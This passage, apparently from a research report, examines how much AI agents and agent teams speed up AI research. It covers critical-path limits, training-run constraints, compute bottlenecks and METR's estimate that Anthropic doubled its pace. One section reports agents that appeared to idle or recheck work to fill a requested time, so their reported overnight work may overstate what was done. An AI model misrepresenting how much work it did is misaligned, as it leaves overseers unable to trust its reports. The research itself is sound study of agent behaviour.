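Stopping tests early mostly saves time when tests compete for machines. With ten candidate designs, ten-day tests and two machines, testing everything takes 50 days. If the company runs each test for two days and then continues only the two most promising ones, it finishes in 18 days, though it may drop a design that would have done well later. With ten machines, all the tests would finish on day 10, so stopping eight of them early would save money but no time, unless the early results were enough to pick the winner.

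### How much time do teams of agents save?

Some AI developers now train models to divide up work with the critical path in mind. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an "agent swarm" in which a main agent creates helpers, called subagents, and gives them parts of the task. Its developers limit a run by its critical steps:

critical steps = Σₜ (*S*ₜ,main + maxᵢ *S*ₜ,ᵢ)

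For each stage *t* of the run, the formula adds the main agent's own steps to the steps of the slowest subagent in that stage. If the main agent takes one step to start three subagents that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, and one more step to combine their results, the run has 64 steps in total but 42 critical steps. Splitting the 40-step part evenly among four subagents would reduce the number of critical steps to 14, while splitting the other two parts instead would leave it at 42.

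The developers had to train the main agent to use subagents sensibly. It tended to do all the work itself, so they rewarded it for creating subagents. That reward could lead it to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so they added another for finished subtasks. By the end of training, they had phased out both rewards, leaving only the one for solving the task.

On WideSearch, a test in which agents collect many facts from the web, the swarm reached the same scores 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, with the largest gain at the highest target score. This is close to a best case, because agents can look up most of the facts separately. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* reports the same range for the newer Kimi K2.6, measured in critical steps on large searches. That model can direct up to 300 subagents, so even on a task that suits them, the speedup is far below the number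 of subagents available.

Running more subagents at once doesn't reliably save more time. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had ten models direct subagents on 400 tasks of eight types. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once but saved less time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The researchers conclude that dividing the task well, with little repeated work or needless waiting, matters more than the number of subagents. Their measure probably overstates the time saved by all the models, because it compares the actual time with the time the same steps would have taken one after another. Two subagents doing the same search side by side would therefore count as a gain.

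Dividing a task badly can also make the result worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four types of teams across six benchmarks, with the same total budget of steps for each. On financial analysis, where agents can research different aspects of a company separately, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 35% to 63%. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each action depends on the one before, single agents averaged 57% and the teams between 17% and 35%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to checking the inventory and a third to the crafting, although the first two jobs took almost no time. On fixing software issues, teams did 2% to 15% worse than single agents.

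These figures measure success, not elapsed time, and a fixed budget puts teams at a disadvantage because each member gets fewer steps. A company in a hurry could pay for more steps. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better. But teams tended to lose their advantage on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. As single agents improve, they exceed that rate on more tasks, and saving time becomes the main reason to use a team.

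*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications. Each agent had the least text to process in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. This suggests that coordination adds more work for each agent as teams grow, but it doesn't show at what size adding agents stops saving time, because a team of 20 could process more text per agent and still finish first.

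### Experiments that don't wait for each other

An agent that runs one experiment at a time has to wait for each result before it can do anything else. In machine-learning competitions, where training a model can take hours, this limits it to between 1 and 20 candidate solutions a day on the more demanding tasks, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). The system described in the paper has up to eight workers, each an agent with its own graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that trains AI models. As soon as a worker finishes an experiment, a coordinating program gives it one of the better solutions found so far to improve, so a slow experiment doesn't delay the other workers.

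The researchers ran the system three times on each of 30 past competitions, for 72 hours per run. The table shows its average percentile on the human leaderboards, where 100 means beating everyone.

| Setup | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 worker | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 workers | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 workers | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 workers that share no results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
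| 8 workers with a newer AI model | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

Eight workers achieved slightly more in three hours than one worker did in 24. That is a speedup of about eight, the most the bound on work allows if they are doing the same search. Four workers also matched the single worker's 24-hour result in three hours. This seems to exceed the bound, since one worker could take turns doing all four jobs and finish in 12 hours. The standard errors are almost four points, so this may be due to chance. The researchers also suggest that several workers explore more varied solutions and are less likely to get stuck.

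Doubling the number of workers from four to eight made almost no difference after the first day. The researchers fitted a formula to their results in which the percentile is 100·*g*/(*g* + 1), with

*g* = 0.973 · log(2.631*t* + 1) · log(4.854*N* + 1)

for *N* workers after *t* hours, using logarithms to base 10. According to this formula, a second worker adds seven points after 24 hours, but going from 8 workers to 16 would add only three.

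Sharing results mattered a great deal. When each of the eight workers started from scratch every time, they made quick progress at first but ended up at about the same level as a single worker that built on its earlier solutions. Trying many first ideas at once couldn't replace a long series of improvements. The newer AI model saved about as much time as the extra workers did, presumably because it proposed better experiments. With it, eight workers needed three hours to reach the level that had taken the older model 24.

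None of the setups made the workers wait for each other at the end of each round, so the results show the effect of adding workers but not how much of the gain comes from avoiding that wait.

### Do agents use their time well?

Agents can work nights and weekends, but this helps only if they keep making progress. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems from scientists, most of them at US national laboratories. The researchers set no time limit and restarted agents up to five times if their work was incomplete. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' conditions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro typically ran for 19.5 hours and met 52% of the problem-specific criteria, while GPT-5.6 Sol typically ran for 2.9 hours and met 75%.

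The researchers compared running times with results using Somers' *D*, which is the share of pairs of runs in which the longer run did better minus the share in which it did worse. Between different agents working on the same problem, *D* was −0.32, so longer runs tended to go with worse papers, largely because the slowest agents were also among the weakest. For the same agent on different problems, *D* was −0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.14, which is consistent with no relationship. Extra time could still help, because harder problems may both take longer and go worse, hiding the benefit. Testing this would require giving the same agent different amounts of time for the same problem.

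*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three agents on 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to automated research. It asked each agent to work on every task for three different lengths of time, from about a minute to 60 hours depending on the task. The longest request was typically 16 times the shortest. Scores were the same at the shortest and longest requests for nearly two-thirds of the tasks, and rose for only about a quarter. On one computer-use task, though, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Many of the tasks were questions that an agent either can or can't answer, so open-ended research may benefit more from extra time.

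The agents also differed in how closely they followed the request:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | 12.1 times | 5.0 times | 1.9 times |
| Typical error when forecasting its own running time | factor of 2.9 | factor of 3.8 | factor of 2.6 |

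Agents that ended on time hadn't always worked the whole time. In 14 of 158 GPT-6 Astra runs with usable records, the agent seemed to have finished and then paused. In 74 others, it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. An agent that reports eight hours of work overnight may therefore have done much less.

The researchers asked each agent to forecast how long a task would take it, then let it do the task in a separate run without a time limit. All three agents mostly overestimated. After finishing a task, they could say fairly accurately how long it had taken, but mainly because they could read the times in their own logs. When the researchers removed such clues, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4.

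Agents can measure elapsed time with an ordinary clock, but poor forecasts are harder to fix, and they make projects more difficult to run in parallel. To identify the critical branch and decide when a run is late enough to justify starting a duplicate, a coordinator needs to know how long each branch will take. If an agent expects one branch to take ten hours and another to take 20, an error of a factor of 2.6 in either estimate could reverse their order. The coordinator would then assign extra agents to a branch that isn't delaying the project.

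## How far can AI research speed up when experiments and training runs take time?

AI companies use agents to build better AI, and much of the waiting in that work is for computations to finish. A researcher usually tests an idea for improving a model by training a small model, then a larger one, and needs each result before deciding on the next step. The final model comes from a training run that can take months. Agents can write the code and study the results faster than people, but they can shorten the computing time only by finding ways to use fewer, smaller or more efficient runs.

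### Why a training run can't be instant

A language model learns from text by trying to predict it. The training program feeds the model a batch of text, measures the errors in its predictions and slightly changes the model's internal numbers to reduce them. Each such change, or *update*, starts from the numbers that the previous update produced, so the updates have to happen one after another:

minimum time = number of updates × minimum time per update

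A company can reduce the number of updates by using larger batches and having more chips share the work on each one. This helps because a batch is only a sample of text, and a larger sample shows more reliably which way to change the numbers. Beyond a *critical batch size*, though, the direction is already fairly clear and more text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe this with a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018. With a batch of size *B*, one update reduces the model's error by

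Δ = Δₘₐₓ / (1 + *C*/*B*)

where Δₘₐₓ is the reduction from an infinitely large batch and *C* is the critical batch size. If *C* stayed the same throughout a run, the batch size would affect the run as follows.

| Batch size, as a multiple of *C* | Updates, relative to the minimum | Text processed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
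| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Increasing the batch size from the critical size to four times that size saves 38% of the updates but takes 2.5 times as much computation. Increasing it from 10 times the critical size to 100 times saves only 8% of the updates and takes nine times as much computation. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the formula behind these figures as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate.

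In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly. They continued training partly trained models with larger batches and looked for the largest batch that did as well as a smaller one on the same amount of text. During training, the critical size started small, grew rapidly and then leveled off. By enlarging the batch as training went on, they trained a model with a billion parameters (internal numbers) to a slightly better result with 43% fewer updates. If there were enough chips to keep each update as short as before, the run would be 1.75 times as fast.

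Training on more text still takes more updates. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) takes a rule from Zhang and colleagues that the critical batch size grows with the 0.47 power of the amount of text. By that rule, ten times as much text takes about 3.4 times as many updates.

Each update also takes a minimum amount of time, because each layer of a model needs the output of the one before. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a model with 100 blocks, where each update requires 400 multiplications of large tables of numbers, one after another. Each step takes at least nine microseconds, about half for the multiplication itself and the rest for exchanging data with other chips, so an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. At four million tokens (word pieces) per update, a run on ten trillion tokens needs 2.5 million updates, which take at least two and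 a half hours.

No company comes close to that, because it would need an enormous number of chips that spent most of their time idle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also calculated how large a three-month run on Nvidia's H100 chips could be. Above about 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, the chips would start to lose a lot of time waiting for data. Above 2 × 10³¹, the run could not finish in time with any number of chips. These figures could be off by a factor of ten or more, and larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers would raise both limits.

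The lower limit was about 100 times the size of the largest run in 2024. This limit grows with the square of the time available, so a run of that 2024 size could in principle finish in about nine days without wasting much of the chips' capacity. The largest runs take months because companies don't have enough chips to finish sooner, or prefer to use some of them for other things, not because the updates are serial.

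### How long do the largest runs take?

The research group Epoch AI looked at 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest of its time, and found that training time has grown about 1.4-fold per year. It expects this growth to stop when training runs reach around nine months, probably in 2027, though the 90% confidence interval for the date runs from August 2025 to September 2029. On that trend, the largest runs would now take seven or eight months.

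Training runs longer than about nine months don't make sense because a company could get a better model by the same date if it started later, with better algorithms and chips. If these improve at a combined rate *g*, the effective computation in a run of length *t* that ends on a fixed date is proportional to *t*·*e*^(−*gt*), which is greatest when *t* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. These estimates give *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year, so 1/*g* is about 8.6 months.

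Faster research would therefore make long runs less worthwhile. By the same calculation, the longest worthwhile run would be 3.3 months if agents made algorithms improve three times as fast, and about one month if algorithms improved ten times as fast. On the same chips, a one-month run does only about an eighth as much computation as an 8.6-month run, but it would use much newer methods.

### When each update waits for a long task

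The limits above apply to *pretraining*, in which a model learns from text that already exists. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Each update then makes successful behavior more likely, but it can't happen until some attempts are finished.

Suppose an agent is being trained on a task that takes a person four working days, and it works four times as fast, so each attempt takes eight hours. If training consists of 1,000 updates and each waits for a new round of attempts, it takes 8,000 hours, or 333 days. With more chips, the model can make more attempts per round and learn more from each update, but each round still takes eight hours.

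The company can avoid most of this wait by overlapping the attempts with the updates. If it starts a new group of attempts every hour, then after the first eight hours a group finishes every hour, and 1,000 updates take 42 days. But running eight groups at once takes eight times as many chips. Each update also learns from attempts by an older version of the model, which may have made mistakes the current version no longer makes.

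A faster agent shortens only the part of each attempt that it spends thinking and typing. If that takes two of the eight hours and the agent waits for programs to run in the other six, even an infinitely fast agent would still need 250 days to make the attempts one after another. Training on shorter tasks would save more time, if the skills carry over to long ones. Scoring attempts partway through would also save more time, for tasks where it is possible to tell early whether an attempt is going well.

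### What did AI researchers expect?

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much labor. The company's computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

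| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Progress over several years | Implied speedup of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years' worth in 2, 30 years' worth in 10 | 1.5, then 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 5 years' worth in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly over 35 | 60 years' worth in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 years' worth in 0.3, 10 years' worth in 3 to 4 | 10, then about 3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1, 10 years' worth in 1 to 2 | 3, then 5 to 10 |

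Forethought summarizes the researchers' overall estimates as 2 to 20 times the current pace of AI research. Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labor would not help enormously.

The researchers disagreed much more about how much time companies could save on experiments. One thought the experimental part of a project would go 5% faster if no experiment ever had a bug, while two others thought it would go two to five times as fast. Their estimates of the speedup from running experiments at a smaller scale whenever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold. Faster coding helps small experiments the most, because writing the code for them usually takes longer than running them. Bugs waste little time in large experiments, because researchers have usually found them already at a smaller scale.

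The constant-elasticity formula described earlier shows how far apart these guesses are. With equal weights for labor and computing power, 900 times as much labor multiplies the pace by about 2 if *r* is −1, 10 if *r* is −0.2, and 20 if *r* is −0.07. The five answers therefore cover nearly the whole range of plausible values. They were rough guesses from a small group whom the interviewers knew through professional contacts, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

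The imagined workforce has become less hypothetical since March 2024, as public models can now do some tasks that take a person 27 hours. One of the researchers said that fine-tuning used only a small fraction of a company's computing power, but OpenAI has since put much more into training models after pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), this is why GPT-5 could be better than GPT-4.5 with less total training compute. A company that gets more of its progress this way depends less on huge pretraining runs and more on how long each attempt at a task takes.

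Progress in pretraining has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce the error, so this doesn't mean that research is seven times as fast.

### Does computing power cap the speedup?

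The argument for a cap applies the constant-elasticity formula to AI research. The slow input is *R&D compute* (the computing power a company uses for experiments and training rather than for serving customers), and the output is the pace at which AI software improves. With equal weights and *r* = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could make software improve only about 30 times as fast as today. With *r* = −0.4, the value Oberfield and Raval estimated for US manufacturing in 2014, the limit is about six times. Progress would probably also slow after reaching its maximum speed, because new ideas get harder to find.

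Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought research note, thinks the real ceiling is higher, partly because experiments need less computation as algorithms improve. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. The formula assumes that the slow input stays fixed, but the input a company needs is experiments, and their number can grow along with labor even if computing power does not.

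A large and capable workforce could also choose its experiments better, work out more of the theory beforehand, stop unpromising runs early and make every part of the code more efficient. Economic estimates of *r* come from companies that hired more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers compared a company whose researchers were all as good as its median employee with one whose researchers were all as good as its best. Their median guess was that the second company would progress six times as fast.

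Davidson also points out that a company doesn't have to take the most compute-intensive route to better AI. It could extrapolate from small experiments, build better tools around an existing model or use models to produce better training data. If one of these keeps working, a shortage of computing power for the others matters less.

Finally, he argues that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, and that even one below 30 is somewhat implausible, so *r* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This is the weakest of his arguments, because he derives *r* from a guess about the ceiling, which is what is in dispute. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that AI companies will at some point increase their effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

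### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Cheaper experiments help only if they are the ones a company needs. Skeptics can reply that progress depends on *near-frontier experiments*, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs. Suppose a company can afford 500 experiments a year that each use 1% as much computation as its largest run. Its algorithms become twice as efficient, and the company uses this gain to train a better model with the same amount of computation. An experiment at 1% of the new run's size uses as much computation as before, so the company can still afford only 500 a year.

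Large experiments matter because some methods work only at scale. A researcher in the Forethought interviews gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. Agents running thousands of quick experiments on models the size of GPT-2 might have rejected one of the most useful methods in the field.

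How much AI agents can speed up research depends partly on whether smaller training runs predict the results of larger ones. Suppose a company needs 24 days of work to test an idea, plus one day for a small training run, five for a medium one and 30 for a large one, for a total of 60 days. If AI agents did the work instantly, the runs would still take 36 days, a speedup of 1.67. If the medium run also reliably predicted the result of the large one, the company could skip the large run and finish in six days, a speedup of 10.

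Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence that they weren't a tight limit in the past. It is weaker evidence about a company with 900 times as much labor, which might run out of useful small experiments. Such a company could also stop making its models larger for a while. Better algorithms would then reduce the compute needed for near-frontier experiments, but the company would give up the gains from larger models.

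### What do companies' spending choices show?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labor can replace computing power in AI research. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. If a company keeps its costs as low as possible for the research it does, then

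ln(*K*/*H*) = σ · ln(*w*/*c*) + constant

Here *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the wage, *c* is the price of computing power and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages double relative to the price of computing power, a company keeps its computing power per employee the same if σ is 0, doubles it if σ is 1, and multiplies it by six if σ is 2.58.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power was 2.58, because companies bought far more computing power per employee as it got cheaper. When this elasticity is above 1, extra labor can keep making up for scarce computing power, so the scarcity doesn't cap how much research can speed up.

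Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is proportional to research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than prices fell, but companies still paid for them instead of relying more on labor. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company also runs more near-frontier experiments.

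| Data | Elasticity with computing power | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but with different computing prices, the estimated elasticity drops below 1, which would bring back a ceiling on the speedup. The standard error is about 0.1, so it isn't clear whether the true value is above or below 1.

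The data are too thin to settle the matter, with only 27 observations, one per company per year. Some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. The biggest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data cannot show how companies respond when that number changes. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

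The results also come from companies that hired more people of roughly the same kind. None of them had researchers who thought 30 times as fast, so even perfect data from those years would only partly show how much such researchers could speed up AI research.

### Would a company with slower researchers be much worse?

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power.

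| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | None above today's median | Like a future leading AI company | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year for AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. He argues that if going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp speeds up progress at least tenfold, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should do about the same, and his best guess is a factor of 20. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why extra labor would stop being useful at about the speed and skill of today's researchers.

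The constant-elasticity formula offers one possible explanation. If labor and computing power are in balance today and *r* is −0.4, cutting labor to 1/250 (a fiftieth of the time and a fifth of the staff) makes progress 57 times slower, while increasing labor 2,500-fold makes it only five times faster. Similarly, a crop fails without water but doesn't grow a hundred times larger with a hundred times as much.

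Greenblatt doubts that this explains much. The computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold in 12 years, so it would be a coincidence if labor and computing power were in balance right now. But the coincidence disappears if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed far less. Companies may also have adapted their methods to the mix of labor and computing power they had. A company that always had few researchers would probably have automated more of its experiments, and would do better than one that suddenly lost most of its staff.

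The comparison also leaves out waiting time, since Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore any difference in how long a computation can run. They note that AutomatedCorp could not actually spend five of its 50 years on a training run with 50,000 chips. Those five years would last only a tenth of a calendar year, so it would need 2.5 million chips and a run that can be divided among them. For researchers who think 50 times as fast, a one-week experiment feels like almost a year. The factor of 20 is therefore an estimate of what more and better labor can do with a given amount of computing power, and a long series of experiments that each depend on earlier results could reduce it.

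### Does each new model have to be trained from scratch?

A better algorithm doesn't make the agents more capable until a company has trained a new model with it. Suppose a company spends six months on research and then three months training a new model. If agents make the research 20 times as fast, the cycle shrinks from nine months to 3.3, which is only 2.7 times as fast. The company could start a new run every month, but each run would then get only a third of the chips. It would release models more often, but each would still use ideas at least three months old.

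Companies don't train every new model from scratch. The best guess in AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* is that most of OpenAI's models are modifications of one another. OpenAI makes them by giving a small number of base models further training, for example in reasoning. GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.5 came largely from such later training. But changing a model's basic design or most of its training text usually requires a new base model.

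A new base model may take less time to train than the last one. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient, a company can match the result of its three-month run in about nine days, or train for a month and get the equivalent of ten months with the old algorithms. The faster research goes, the more often a company can make this choice, but if it wants new models sooner, it has to accept a smaller improvement each time.

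A company that reuses a base model saves a larger share of its training time when the training that follows is shorter. In the example with eight-hour attempts, 1,000 updates take 42 days if attempts overlap with updates and 333 days if they don't. Skipping a three-month pretraining run would cut total training time by about two-thirds in the first case, but only by about a fifth in the second.

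## How much has AI research sped up so far?

The five researchers Forethought interviewed in 2024 were guessing about an AI workforce that didn't exist yet. Since then, agents have taken over much of the coding at leading AI companies, so outsiders can start to check whether models improve faster as a result. In the most thorough attempt, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

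### What METR measured at Anthropic

A METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, doing about as much work as two or three people would full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free for the work.

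The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 this index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, so progress that used to take a year now takes a little over six months. Other ways of analyzing the data give different results.

| Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Main estimate (95% confidence interval) | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
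| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Earlier estimate, without the latest unreleased models | about 1.7 |
| Slope after a one-time jump | 1.63 |

METR says the 1.4 may reflect earlier Anthropic scores that were too low, or Anthropic models that are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The 1.7 comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which points out that Anthropic's unreleased models make the acceleration clearer. The last row is a reanalysis by the pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026) in *dprkay's Shortform*. It assumes that the index jumped when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and then rose along a steeper line. A single unusually good model could cause a jump, so only the steeper line would show that research has become faster.

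METR's own judgment is about as wide as the table. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

According to Epoch AI, growth in the best score on its index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so Anthropic's recent pace is about twice a pace that was already unusually fast. But the earlier acceleration shows that a new training method can almost double the rate of progress, so a second doubling doesn't prove that agents caused it.

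Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep other developers from using the information to speed up. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

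Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In a document released to the public in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators.

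### What a doubling implies about waits

If Anthropic's whole speedup of 1.9 came from finishing the same projects sooner, then by Amdahl's law, the serial share of its research time before the speedup was at most 53%. That share includes any waits that agents can't shorten.

But Anthropic could also have doubled its progress by running more projects side by side, in which case the doubling would put no limit on the serial share. Two comments by Anthropic staff suggest this. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a forum post that quotes them, one said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another credited AI with letting them try many more experiments at once. METR's public figures don't separate the two effects.

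METR also looked for limits that might stop the pace from rising further and found no obvious bottleneck over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This part of the assessment matters most for the years ahead, but it is also one of the hardest to judge because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### Did computing power do half the work?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a role in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

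Training compute is only part of R&D compute, however. The rest goes to experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic must have increased it a great deal. Researchers who produce ideas faster need more chips to test them on. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

pace of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

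If AI doubles the researchers' output and experiment compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. Each additional chip also becomes worth 1.46 times as much. If the price of chips is constant, the company should keep buying them until the value of an additional chip falls back to its old level, which happens when the company has twice as many chips. Progress is then twice as fast as before AI. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes from labor and 45% from compute.

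Applied to METR's 80%, this gives AI 44% of the acceleration and compute 36%, with the remaining 20% unexplained. AI's share drops below half.

The price of chips is the weak point, as Tadepalli acknowledges. A company that wants more computing power for experiments has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and from customers, and each further chip probably costs it more than the last. If the cost of additional compute rises with the power *e* of the amount used, AI's share of the combined gain from labor and compute is

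(0.55 + *e*) / (1 + *e*)

| Rise in the cost of additional compute per doubling | AI's share of the combined gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15 times | 63% | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli's headline claim is that AI's share of the whole acceleration is below half, but a cost increase of just 15% with every doubling would be enough to overturn it. He stresses that AI would account for 80% of the combined gain only if the cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, which does seem like a lot.

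Anthropic may also have been slow to adjust. Barlark quotes Tadepalli as saying he would be "shocked" if AI companies weren't constantly reconsidering how to allocate their compute, but full adjustment is still a strong assumption. If experiment compute would have tripled in a year anyway, and AI doubled the researchers' output over that year, the company would have needed six times its starting experiment compute by the end of the year to adjust fully. If Anthropic made less than about three-quarters of the adjustment (on a logarithmic scale), AI's share is again above half.

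Other evidence supports Tadepalli's view. He cites Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labor's exponent should be below 0.5, and AI would get less of the credit. Labor and compute may also be harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, which would limit AI's share of the credit even if chips became expensive.

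If we accept METR's 80%, a share of roughly half to two-thirds seems easier to defend than 44% or 80%. But the calculation starts from a guess, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the company's compute for experiments grew.

The two estimates may also measure different things. If Anthropic bought more chips because agents had made its researchers faster, then without the agents it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra experiments. In that sense AI caused the entire 80%. The split between faster researchers and extra experiments matters more for predicting what happens when chips run short. One Anthropic researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." If that is typical, more coding agents would help little at a company that can't buy more chips.

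### What eight times as much code implies

Another approach is to measure what researchers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added about eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain.

Counting code has an advantage over asking people how much faster they feel, because people can misjudge their own speed. In METR's early-2025 experiment, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In March 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that AI made them four times as productive. Greenblatt doubted that figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, at least if it meant that AI was as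 useful as having every employee work four times as fast.

In July 2026, Kwa calculated what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's total output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't speed up anything else they do. The simplest model is

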